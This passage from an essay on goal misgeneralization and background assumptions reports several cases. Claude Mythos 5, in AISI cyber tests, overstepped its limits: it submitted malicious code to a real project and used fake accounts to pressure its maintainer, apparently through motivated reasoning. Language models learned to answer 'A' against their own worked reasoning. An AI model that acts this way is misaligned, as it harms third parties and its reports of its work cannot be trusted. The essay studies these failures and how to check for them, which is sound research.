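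The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded at 1%. ACCEL succeeded in every game, at every share above zero, when it had access to the exact best score for each level. That information is seldom available. Without it, the methods estimated the best score from the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on a level. In the game with keys and chests, an agent seldom gets a high reward by luck in the levels that matter, so the estimated regret was too low. The adversary therefore neglected those levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

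The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can produce. If there are no distinguishing levels to start with, replay cannot find any. ACCEL can still succeed if its random changes can move the cheese, but in the main experiments they could not. For the backup agent, the simulator would have to include computers with unmounted disks, so somebody must already have represented mounting in it, even if they did not realize that it was important. The reward also has to be correct in the rare levels, which designers may have thought about least.

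### How earlier training affects later goals

The experiments so far involve a single course of training, but today's AI systems go through several. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's whole training history predicts its goals. Their agents searched mazes for an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another. Brown and Young then put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

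The agents' choices were mostly consistent, although training had not taught them how to choose between two objects. A single score per object, calculated separately for each agent, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

The choices also depended on the first goal, because features from the first stage kept some of their value after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

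Brown and Young explain these effects with a small mathematical model. In a simplified form, the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and the probability that the agent goes to it when it is the only object is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training on an object raises both its features by the same amount until v reaches a target T:

increase for each feature = (T − v) / 2

Suppose T is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%, and all values start at zero. The agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross:

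| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After the black cross as well | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| For comparison, after only the black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross already has a value of 2 because of its shape, so black and cross rise by only 1 each. Red keeps its value of 2. If the agent then chooses between a red ring and a black ring, it will usually go to the red one, even though its most recent training rewarded black. If the stages were reversed, it would favour the black one.

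In the full model, some features also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, whose training histories included 190 in which some mazes contained a distracting object. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences among agents.

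Shape generally mattered more than colour in these experiments, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze. Their agent trained on a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it picked the gem 89% of the time. Both groups used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so the type of network and task is not enough to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Brown and Young's model has to learn this from other agents trained in the same setting. Brown and Young also tested only one network design, with one training run for each history.

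### Language models that learned to answer "A"

Goal misgeneralization is harder to identify in language models because it is often unclear what their training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave detailed tips for stealing from a grocery shop, although it was supposed to be harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful requests, in which case the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the fault was in the reward rather than in how the model generalized.

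Further training on a narrow subject can make a language model behave badly across many subjects. This is called emergent misalignment, and it is similarly doubtful whether it counts as goal misgeneralization. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses the two together as cases of unintended generalization. But the training data in such experiments often consists of bad behaviour, such as harmful advice. When training rewards the wrong thing, the result does not meet the definition of goal misgeneralization, even if the bad behaviour spreads surprisingly far.

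In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) avoided this problem with a counterpart of CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and trained ten language models on them by reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A, so every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The test used new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

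Many of the models had learned to choose option A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the test problems right, about the same as guessing. After the same training with shuffled options, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B was much larger but also fell to 31% correct. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy, so the outcome depended on model family as well as size.

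The models' written reasoning shows that some of them could still do the mathematics. They worked out the correct number and then chose A, even when A contained a different number. According to another language model acting as judge, Qwen2.5-3B did this in 66% of its answers, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. A stricter automatic check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%. The true rate is uncertain, but both methods found a large increase.

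The first two stages of training may have contributed. In the first, the models gave only a letter, and in the second, they gave the letter before their reasoning. They could have learned to choose A during these stages, when their reasoning could not affect the answer.

"Choose A" also barely counts as a goal. By the test that Langosco and colleagues proposed, a model that always gives the same letter looks more like a device following a fixed rule than an agent pursuing something. The tendency to choose A did carry over to other subjects, though. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for 77% of 50 questions on subjects such as biology and management, compared with 27% after training with shuffled options. On a single question that offered a harmful option and honest work, it chose the harmful one in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. A test that used only the first order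 would have wrongly suggested that the model had learned to prefer harm.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Some recovered on mathematics problems, including Qwen2.5-3B, which almost stopped contradicting its own reasoning. But two of the Llama 3.2-3B runs still chose A for more than 70% of questions on other subjects. More varied training in one subject did not reliably remove the habit in others, so a developer who tested only mathematics could have missed it.

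## Can a failed assumption explain a wrong goal?

The language models that learned to answer "A" did well while the correct answer was option A and badly when it was not. An agent that backs up photographs without checking the disk does well while the disk is mounted. This resemblance suggests that goal misgeneralization might be a form of the qualification problem. As an argument, the proposal is:

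1. If a policy succeeds only when some condition holds, it depends on that condition.
2. A policy that depends on a condition without checking it assumes the condition.
3. Goal misgeneralization happens when such a condition, true throughout training, becomes false.
4. So goal misgeneralization is the failure of a background assumption.

If the argument is correct, an agent that seems to have the wrong goal is only mistaken about the world, and telling it the missing fact should correct it.

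### From depending on a condition to assuming it

A condition can be true throughout training even if the policy doesn't depend on it. For example, one of Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents only ever found coins near the end of the level in training, but it later looked for them everywhere. Showing that a policy depends on a condition takes an experiment in which the condition is false.

The claim that misgeneralization happens when such a condition becomes false is nearly true by definition. If an agent earned a high reward in training and earns little in a new environment, some difference between the two environments must explain the drop. But a change can also make an agent incompetent, as when Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down and the agent got stuck. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent stays competent.

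The step from depending to assuming is weak because the meaning of "success" changes between the two. Suppose two people walk to the railway station every morning, one to catch a train and the other for exercise. One day there are no trains. An observer who thinks both are commuting will say that both wrongly assumed the trains were running, but only the commuter did, because the other person's walk succeeds with or without trains.

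CoinRun's designers count a run as a success if the agent gets the coin, so the success of running right depends on the coin being at the right-hand end. But if the agent is only trying to reach the right-hand end, its goal doesn't depend on the coin, and it has assumed nothing about where the coin is. An agent that wants the coin and assumes it is to the right can behave in exactly the same way.

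### When training cannot tell two goals apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They ask whether training can guarantee that an AI system honestly reports its beliefs, and in the process they prove a general result about goals.

They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every situation that training uses, exactly the same policies are best for both. With U for the intended goal and Ũ for a substitute, the condition for every training situation σ is:

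best policies for U in σ = best policies for Ũ in σ

The substitute Ũ is substantially divergent if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U. CoinRun closely fits this definition when the coin is always at the right-hand end in training. Getting the coin and reaching the end then require the same moves, but they require different moves once the coin is elsewhere.

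Friedl and colleagues then suppose that training may produce any agent that behaves optimally in the training situations. They prove a lemma that if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ as well as possible everywhere. Its behaviour in training is also the best possible for U, so training may produce it under their assumption. But it does very badly on U in the situation where the goals diverge.

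The agent in this proof has a correct model of its environment. In CoinRun, such an agent would know where the coin is and still run to the end of the level. Misgeneralization can therefore occur without any false belief, so the argument's conclusion does not hold in general.

But the lemma shows only what training may produce. Real training methods favor some policies over others that do equally well, and running right was apparently easier to learn than looking for a coin. The lemma also doesn't rule out false beliefs in particular cases. An agent that wanted the coin but could never stop believing that the coin was on the right would also satisfy the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization, because the definition depends only on which goal fits the agent's choices.

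Exact ambiguity is also rarer than misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a single training level with the coin on the left would distinguish the two goals, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that agents can still pursue the wrong goal when a small share of training levels distinguish them.

In another example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's answers. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the agent may learn either to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would say. These goals require different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to see. An agent that calls such code correct might be aiming at the truth and wrongly trusting the engineer, or it might have spotted the fault but be aiming to match the engineer's verdict.

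### Why watching the agent does not settle it

Watching an agent for longer is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is true even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every state. The paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by observing them, but its mathematics applies to any agent with a policy.

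Two components explain a policy π. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The proof is one line, since there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. For an agent that runs past a coin to the right-hand end of a level, all of these explanations are compatible:

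| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| The coin | Well, except that it believes the coin is at the right-hand end |
| To reach the right-hand end | Well, and with true beliefs |
| Nothing | It runs right whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To stay away from the right-hand end | It chooses whatever is worst by its own standard |

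The last three look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any compatible pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. The explanations in the third and fourth rows add almost nothing to the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes, which makes it longer. The last explanation reverses the reward and the planner of the second, which takes only a few extra symbols.

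This part of the argument is semi-formal because it needs a "reasonable" programming language, and somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation has a one-letter name. But whatever the language, an observer needs assumptions about how rational the agent is, and in what way, to infer a goal from its behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People share many of them, which is why nobody seriously thinks that a chess player who wins every game is trying to lose and failing.

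Langosco and colleagues' proposed test for goal misgeneralization also needs such assumptions, because someone has to choose in advance which rewards and fixed rules to average over.

### Correcting the belief

Correcting an agent's false assumption is a useful way to test whether that assumption or a wrong goal explains its misbehaviour. The correction should change the agent's behaviour if the false assumption was the only cause, but make no difference if the agent has the wrong goal. The test requires only that the agent be rational enough to act on a fact relevant to its goal once it has taken the fact in.

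For the trained backup agent, one could put a list of mounted disks in front of it, with the backup disk missing, just before it deletes the photographs. The table shows what three different agents would do:

| What the agent learns | It wants the folder backed up, then deleted | It wants an empty folder | It has a fixed habit of issuing two commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Copies and deletes | Copies and deletes | Copies and deletes |
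| The backup disk is not mounted | Stops before deleting | Copies and deletes | Copies and deletes |
| The delete command does not work | Looks for another way to delete | Looks for another way to delete | Issues the same command |

The news about the disk lets the tester distinguish the agent with the intended goal from the other two. To distinguish a wrong goal from a habit, the tester also has to correct a belief that matters to the suspected wrong goal, such as the belief that the delete command works.

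If the agent stops, this is good evidence that it was relying on a false assumption, as long as the message did not also work as an instruction. For example, the agent may read "the disk is not mounted" as a request to stop. If the agent carries on, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have the wrong goal or may have failed to take in the fact or use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recommended walking to the car wash even when the prompt said that the car was parked at home, and there is no reason to think that it had the wrong goal.

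The tester therefore also has to check that the belief changed. The easiest way is to ask the agent, but its answer is useful only if it reports its beliefs honestly and has the same beliefs when it acts. Friedl and colleagues' main theorem is that no training based only on an agent's behaviour is certain to make it honest if the people or programs judging its answers could make mistakes somewhere outside training, even if every judgement in training is correct.

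### The coin in plain view

In CoinRun, the moved coin appears in the images the agent receives, but the agent runs past it. If the agent wanted the coin and merely expected it to be further on, seeing it should have corrected that expectation and led the agent to collect it.

A failed assumption does not explain the agent's behavior even if the agent never recognized the coin and so never had its belief corrected. It may well not have recognized the coin, since making the coin invisible had hardly any effect on its reward. But this network learned everything it knows about coins from the game, so if it cannot tell a coin from the scenery, it makes little sense to say that it wants one.

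A better version says that the agent wants reward, however it is described, and assumes that reward lies at the right-hand end. The critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, did make a false prediction of this kind. It assigned higher value to positions just before the end wall, where there was usually nothing to collect in the new levels. But this prediction does not explain the agent's behaviour, because the critic does not choose the agent's moves, and the agent ran straight past those positions when the wall was permeable.

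The experiment does not show whether the agent had a goal at all. Running right while dodging monsters takes skill, but one explanation in the table above is that the agent has no goal and runs right anyway.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Looking inside an agent can reveal things that its behaviour does not. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in or near the top right corner.

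They began with about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reaches a square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was far from indifferent to cheese. A statistical model using only three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps needed to get there. An agent trying only to save steps would ignore the straight-line distance, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to attract this agent.

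Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It contains 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with those from a different maze and recorded how often this changed the agent's preferred move at the dividing square. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

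These channels work much like a belief about where the cheese is. They usually match the facts, and changing them can change where the agent goes. This makes it hard to argue that the agent goes to the corner because it assumes the cheese is there. The network has information about the cheese's real position and sometimes does not act on it. When the researchers inserted a cheese position into these channels, the agent went there if it was close to the corner but ignored it if it was far away.

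The result also counts against the simple alternative that the agent wants to reach the corner, since it usually chose the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the layout of the maze determines which one it pursues. Another possibility is that the agent lacks skill, because the later layers of its network never needed information about distant cheese in training and so make poor use of it. Other parts of the network must track the cheese in addition to the 11 channels, because moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing those channels.

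### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

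The model had called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were simulated. This looks like an ordinary false assumption, since the attack would have been harmless if the maintainer had been part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this explanation, carried out for AISI. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs, they asked the model whether an attack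 would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

After about four additions of information, the model said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, though, it went on with the attack in every sample.

If we take the answers at face value, the model's belief changed but its behaviour did not, which counts against a false assumption as the explanation. But the model may have believed something different while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it sometimes still described the target as simulated after all the additions. It and the other models they tested often attacked without considering harm to real people. So the model may have had the fact available but not used it, as with the parked car.

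Some of the evidence suggests more than an oversight. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is partly to be expected, because the maintainer was real and there was less need for bad arguments to show it. But the model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, without new evidence. It also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

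Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The proposal treats the assumption as the cause of the attack, but if they are right, the model assumed the target was simulated because it was set on finishing the task and the assumption made the attack acceptable. Correcting the belief would then do little, since the same pressure to finish the task would produce another excuse.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary had a much larger effect, and the model attacked in only three of 25 samples. This shows that the model read the summary and was able to stop. But the new section was an instruction, not a fact about the maintainer, so the result does not show that a mistaken belief had caused the attacks.

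The replay also cannot show that this was goal misgeneralization, because we don't know that training rewarded the intended behaviour. The researchers suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they had no details of the training. If it rewarded completion whatever the consequences, the reward was at fault. The replays were also simulations, as the models sometimes suspected, so a model that called its target simulated was in one sense right.

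### Can any failure count as a false assumption?

Critics can object that the proposal could explain any behaviour, because an observer can always find some condition under which the agent's behaviour would have been right and then say that the agent assumed it. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem makes this objection precise. Whatever goal we attribute to the agent, some planner fits its behaviour, and the planner includes the agent's false beliefs.

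For the incidents with files and databases, it was enough to ask whether the same commands would have been right if some condition in the environment had been different. This test separates false assumptions from typing errors and disobedience, but not from wrong goals. Every case of goal misgeneralization passes the test, because the behaviour was right in some training situations.

A stricter rule is that the supposed assumption has to predict something new. If the CoinRun agent wants the coin and assumes the coin is by the end wall, it should stop or look around when it gets there and finds nothing. When the wall was permeable, the agent kept going. Saying that it must have assumed the coin was further to the right adds a belief to explain a result we already have, and we could do the same after any other result. The belief-correction test avoids this because the tester has to name the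 assumption beforehand and say what the agent will do without it.

### The designer's assumption

Another objection is that the designer made the false assumption, not the agent. A small network that plays a video game has no opinion about where coins are usually found. That opinion belonged to the person who trained it on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and then expected it to look for coins.

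This seems right, and it gives the proposal a form that works. The designer also has a plan, which is to train an agent on some levels and have it collect coins on others. The plan succeeds if training has made the agent pursue coins, or if every later level has its coin at the right-hand end. A designer who has never thought about the difference between pursuing coins and heading for the right-hand end is relying on at least one of these conditions without stating or checking it. That is a background assumption in the full sense. Success in training cannot confirm that the agent pursues coins, because either goal would lead it to the coin on the training levels.

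When a designer expects an agent's goal to carry over to new situations and it does not, a background assumption in her plan has failed, whatever the agent wanted or believed. Langosco and colleagues did not assume the goal would carry over, since they moved the coin to find out what would happen.

An agent can share its designer's assumption if she has written it into the agent's model as a default or an axiom. A learned policy may contain no such assumption, in which case only the designer holds it.

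### When a goal comes apart

Asking whether the agent wants the coin or the right-hand end assumes that it wants one of them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who worked on both the inference problem and the CoinRun algorithm ACE, describes another possibility, that the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation. He calls this model splintering.

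In his example, an AI system gets its reward from pictures of faces. The smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the others have the word "sad". As long as the expression and the word always agree, the system does not need to distinguish between them. Then it gains the ability to change the words and can produce a gloomy face labelled "happy", but the old goal does not determine whether that picture satisfies it.

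In science, too, an old concept may have one obvious successor or several. Armstrong mentions temperature, which once covered both how hot something is and how hot it feels. Physicists now define the first through energy and entropy, and the second has become a question about the nervous system.

On this view, training gave the CoinRun agent something that covered both a false belief about the coin and a wish to reach the right-hand end, without being definitely either, and moving the coin separated the two. This describes the training data well, since nothing in the data favoured one reading. It describes the trained network less convincingly, because the network's response to a moved coin was fixed before anyone moved one, and the agent ran right quite consistently. The maze agent fits the idea better, because it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

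Splintering resembles the backup agent's need to divide up its record of successful copies once it learned about unmounted disks. More facts about disks would help the agent divide the record correctly. But when a goal divides, more facts about coins and walls won't show which half the designers meant. The designers have to say which one they meant, as the person did by picking one of the two rewards that ACE proposed.

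### Knowing and caring

It would be reassuring if failed assumptions explained wrong goals, because an agent with false assumptions should improve as it learns more. But an agent may know everything relevant and still pursue the wrong goal.

Suppose that training rewards an AI system for making people happy, and that once deployed it locks people up and gives them drugs that keep them euphoric. The system might do this even if it could explain why the result is not happiness, as today's language models already can. That understanding might not steer its actions, so making the system cleverer might not prevent the behavior.

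Human beings are an example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and this gave people a desire for sex. People who use contraception know how it affects the number of their descendants, and telling them about evolution does not make them stop. It would be odd to say that they wrongly assume that sex leads to children.

Under the definitions in use, a goal is wrong if it differs from what the designers intended, and it is attributed to the agent if it predicts what the agent does. The agent need not have had the right idea and extended it badly, as the word "misgeneralization" suggests. For a simple network, "wants to go right" may be only a convenient summary of its behaviour. In that case, asking whether it has a wrong goal or a false assumption is worthwhile only where the two descriptions predict different behaviour.

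### Which cases the account fits

The proposal fits best when the agent could not see that the condition had changed, and it behaved differently once it found out. When Claude Opus 5 saw that it had emptied a live database, it stopped and told the developer. An agent whose goal was an empty database would have had no reason to stop or tell anyone. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always changed its advice about the car wash after somebody asked how the car would get washed. Neither is a case of goal misgeneralization in the usual sense.

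The proposal explains the experiments on goal misgeneralization much less well, because the agents could usually observe the relevant fact. The moved coin was on the screen. The agent that followed the anti-expert received its own penalties as an input. The agent that kept collecting shields could have seen that no monsters were left. These agents may not have known how to interpret such facts, because they had never needed to in training. But that is a gap in what they learned, and a message about the coin or the monsters would not have filled it.

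The clearest counterexample comes from the models that worked out a different answer in writing and then chose option A. If the writing reflects what they had worked out, they chose A after correcting any assumption that it was the right answer.

A trained backup agent could still fit the definition, because an unmounted disk is hard to notice and the path looks the same without it. If the definition is purely behavioural, an agent that deletes the only good copy of the photographs might count as competently pursuing the goal of emptying a folder. If the same agent stopped as soon as it saw the list of mounted disks, the better explanation would be that it had wanted to keep the photographs safe and had assumed the disk was mounted.

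## Checking, asking and limiting the damage

An agent that would stop if it saw the list of mounted disks still needs something to make it look. Varied training can make looking a habit, and a prompt can make a model state the conditions its plan depends on before it starts. While the plan is under way, checks and questions can reveal that an assumption is false, and limits on what the agent can do reduce the harm if nobody finds out.

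### Working backwards from the goal

The oldest of these remedies is execution monitoring, which means checking, while a plan is being carried out, that the conditions for its remaining steps still hold. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX, the program that carried out the plans STRIPS made for a wheeled robot called Shakey. Making a new plan after every step would have avoided many problems, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, rejected this as too inefficient. PLANEX instead worked out which facts still mattered at each point in the plan.

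These facts form a kernel. In a plan with n steps:

- Kernel n + 1, after the last step, contains the facts that make the goal true.
- Kernel i, just before step i, contains the preconditions of step i and everything in kernel i + 1 that step i does not produce.

Suppose the backup agent's model includes mounting, and its plan has three steps:

```
1  mount(backup)          needs:     the disk is plugged in
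                          produces:  the disk is mounted
2  copy(photos, backup)   needs:     the folder exists, the disk is mounted
                          produces:  a copy is on the disk
3  delete(photos)         needs:     the folder exists, a copy is on the disk
                          produces:  the original is gone

goal: a copy is on the disk, the original is gone
```

Kernel 4 is the goal, which is that a copy is on the disk and the original is gone. Deleting the original achieves the second condition, so kernel 3 requires only that the copy is on the disk and the folder exists. Copying produces the copy, so kernel 2 requires that the folder exists and the disk is mounted. Mounting achieves the latter, so kernel 1 requires that the folder exists and the disk is plugged in.

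A triangle table stores all the kernels at once. Each row lists what a step needs, and each column shows where those facts come from:

| | True at the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 needs | disk plugged in | | | |
| Step 2 needs | folder exists | disk mounted | | |
| Step 3 needs | folder exists | | copy on disk | |
| Goal needs | | | copy on disk | original gone |

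Kernel i is the rectangle formed by row i and the rows below it, without the columns for step i and later steps. Kernel 3, for example, is the last two rows of the first three columns. Many facts belong to several kernels, so one false entry can rule out several of them, and PLANEX never has to test the same entry twice in a search.

Before every step, PLANEX looks for the highest-numbered kernel whose facts are all true, and carries out the step that follows it. If the disk is already mounted, kernel 2 is true and PLANEX skips step 1. If the copy fails with an error, kernel 3 is false but kernel 2 is still true, so PLANEX copies again. If someone unplugs the disk before the copy, no kernel is true, so PLANEX calls STRIPS to find a way to make one true. If STRIPS finds a way, PLANEX carries it out and continues with the original plan. If the disk comes loose after the copy, PLANEX goes ahead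 with the deletion, which is correct because kernel 3 doesn't require the disk to be mounted.

Fikes illustrates all this with an imagined run in which the robot must push three boxes together. Its model has one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, takes a picture, adds the box to its model and tries again. It then fails to find the first box at the position in its model, takes another picture and corrects the position. This box is already next to the second one, so PLANEX skips pushing them together. When the robot finds the door closed, STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors, and PLANEX then completes the last step of the original plan.

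PLANEX compares the kernels with the robot's model of the world, so it depends on the camera and the touch sensors to correct the model. According to Fikes, success is also guaranteed only if actions have the effects in their descriptions. If the backup agent's model leaves out mounting, no kernel will include it, and PLANEX will delete the photographs.

### Finding the default that was false

PLANEX can repeat a step or call for a new plan, but it does not work out why the step failed. Martin and Thielscher, in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, added this using Thielscher's theory of abnormalities. Their program plans on the default that actions succeed, and it does no extra work as long as they do. If an action fails or lacks its usual effect, at least one default must have been false. The program then does the following:

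1. It goes through the whole sequence of actions again in its model, suspending one default at a time.
2. It accepts an explanation only if it accounts for the failure and agrees with any earlier failures. The designer ranks the defaults, so that the program tries the likelier faults first.
3. It adds the fault to its description of the current state and makes a new plan.

For example, when the robot Robbie cannot move a block, the program tries a gripper fault as the explanation first and a stuck block second. But it ranks one stuck block above two separate gripper faults.

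They tested the program on a LEGO robot that delivered objects between offices on a cardboard floor plan, following black lines between bright markers. When something unexpected happened, the program concluded that the robot had missed a marker long before, worked out where the robot was, and planned a new route. Missing the marker was a silent failure, and the program could trace it because a later observation didn't fit. Gemini CLI could have reasoned the same way when it found no folder to move the files back from.

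The search looks for only one false default at a time, and only among defaults that somebody has written. The designers had defined two kinds of abnormality for the LEGO robot, so the program would have left a fault of a third kind unexplained or wrongly attributed it to one of those two.

### A second look before each change

Language-model agents usually have no written preconditions from which to compute kernels, so recent systems rely on a model to supply them. *ACCORD* identifies two patterns in failures where the agent acted without information it needed. In one, the agent finds a note or record, assumes its format and processes it without opening it. In the other, the agent doesn't look for tools beyond those it already knows, as when it deleted a payment card from only one application. In both, the agent treats looking as optional once it is confident enough.

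In other failures, the agent already had the necessary fact in its record, often many steps back or buried in a long response. This was the main problem in 10 of the 30 AppWorld failures, which Claude Opus 4.6 classified, and in 20 of the 30 ALFWorld failures, which a script classified. The ALFWorld figure may be too high. The script counted a fact as overlooked if the agent had seen the right object but failed to pick it up, treat it or put it in the right place, which can happen for other reasons.

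*ACCORD* puts a second model between the agent's decision and any action that changes the environment. This model collects relevant facts from the record, looks up missing ones with read-only commands, and approves or rejects the action. If it rejects the action, it gives the agent evidence or suggests lookups, but no opinion of its own. The agent also gets two prompts, one to explore the environment before starting and one to inspect content instead of guessing. With GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, the share of completed tasks was:

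| | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| With both prompts | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| With both prompts and the second model | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On the harder tasks, the prompts produced 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained, although *ACCORD* presents the second model as the main part of the system and the prompts as support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved with the whole system, by 4.2 points on the normal tasks and 10.8 on the harder ones. GPT-5-mini's score on the normal tasks fell to 60.1% when it had to criticize and refine its own actions without looking anything up.

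Agents using *ACCORD* made about 1.65 times as many lookups for each change, and every change required extra calls to a model. Under the instructions for AppWorld, the second model must approve an action if it still can't determine whether the action is correct. This lets the agent continue, but rejecting uncertain actions would be safer for deletions. The second model must also look for unverified conditions, such as an empty shopping cart before checkout, so it can catch an assumption the agent never considered if it identifies the relevant condition.

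### Adding the missing step

*ACCORD* can block an action, but the agent still has to find another way. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, give the agent a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the current subgoal on top. A model checks the current subgoal when the agent takes it up, after a failure and after a significant change in the environment. It judges whether the subgoal still serves the task and whether the agent can achieve it now. If a prerequisite is missing, it becomes the new subgoal. After two failures in a row, the model has to choose one of four causes:

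| Cause of the failure | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| A prerequisite is missing | Makes it the new subgoal |
| The subgoal was a bad way to divide up the task | Returns to the goal below it |
| The problem is temporary | Tries again |
| This route cannot work | Marks it as failed and returns to the goal below it |

In one task, the agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment application. Its first search returned an error because it had not logged in. An agent that only alternated between reasoning and acting kept making unauthorized calls and failed 9 of the 10 tests. With the goal stack, the agent recognized that it needed to log in, made logging in a subgoal, and passed all 10.

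The benefit depends on the model and the task. On the harder AppWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 8.6% to 30.7%, while GPT-4o solved only six more tasks out of 417. On household tasks and simulated science experiments, the three models tested gained between 6 and 14 points. The extra checks doubled the amount of text Qwen3.5-9B processed for each harder AppWorld task, but the amount per solved task fell by 44%. In the science experiments, the amount per solved task rose by about 70%. Removing either the checks or the diagnosis sometimes made the agent perform worse than one without a goal stack.

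The method suits failures that produce a clear error, such as a failed login where the message makes the missing step almost obvious. The model checks a subgoal against the record and the latest observation, without looking anything up. It would therefore discover that a disk was unmounted only if it thought of mounting during the check.

### Reading back after every write

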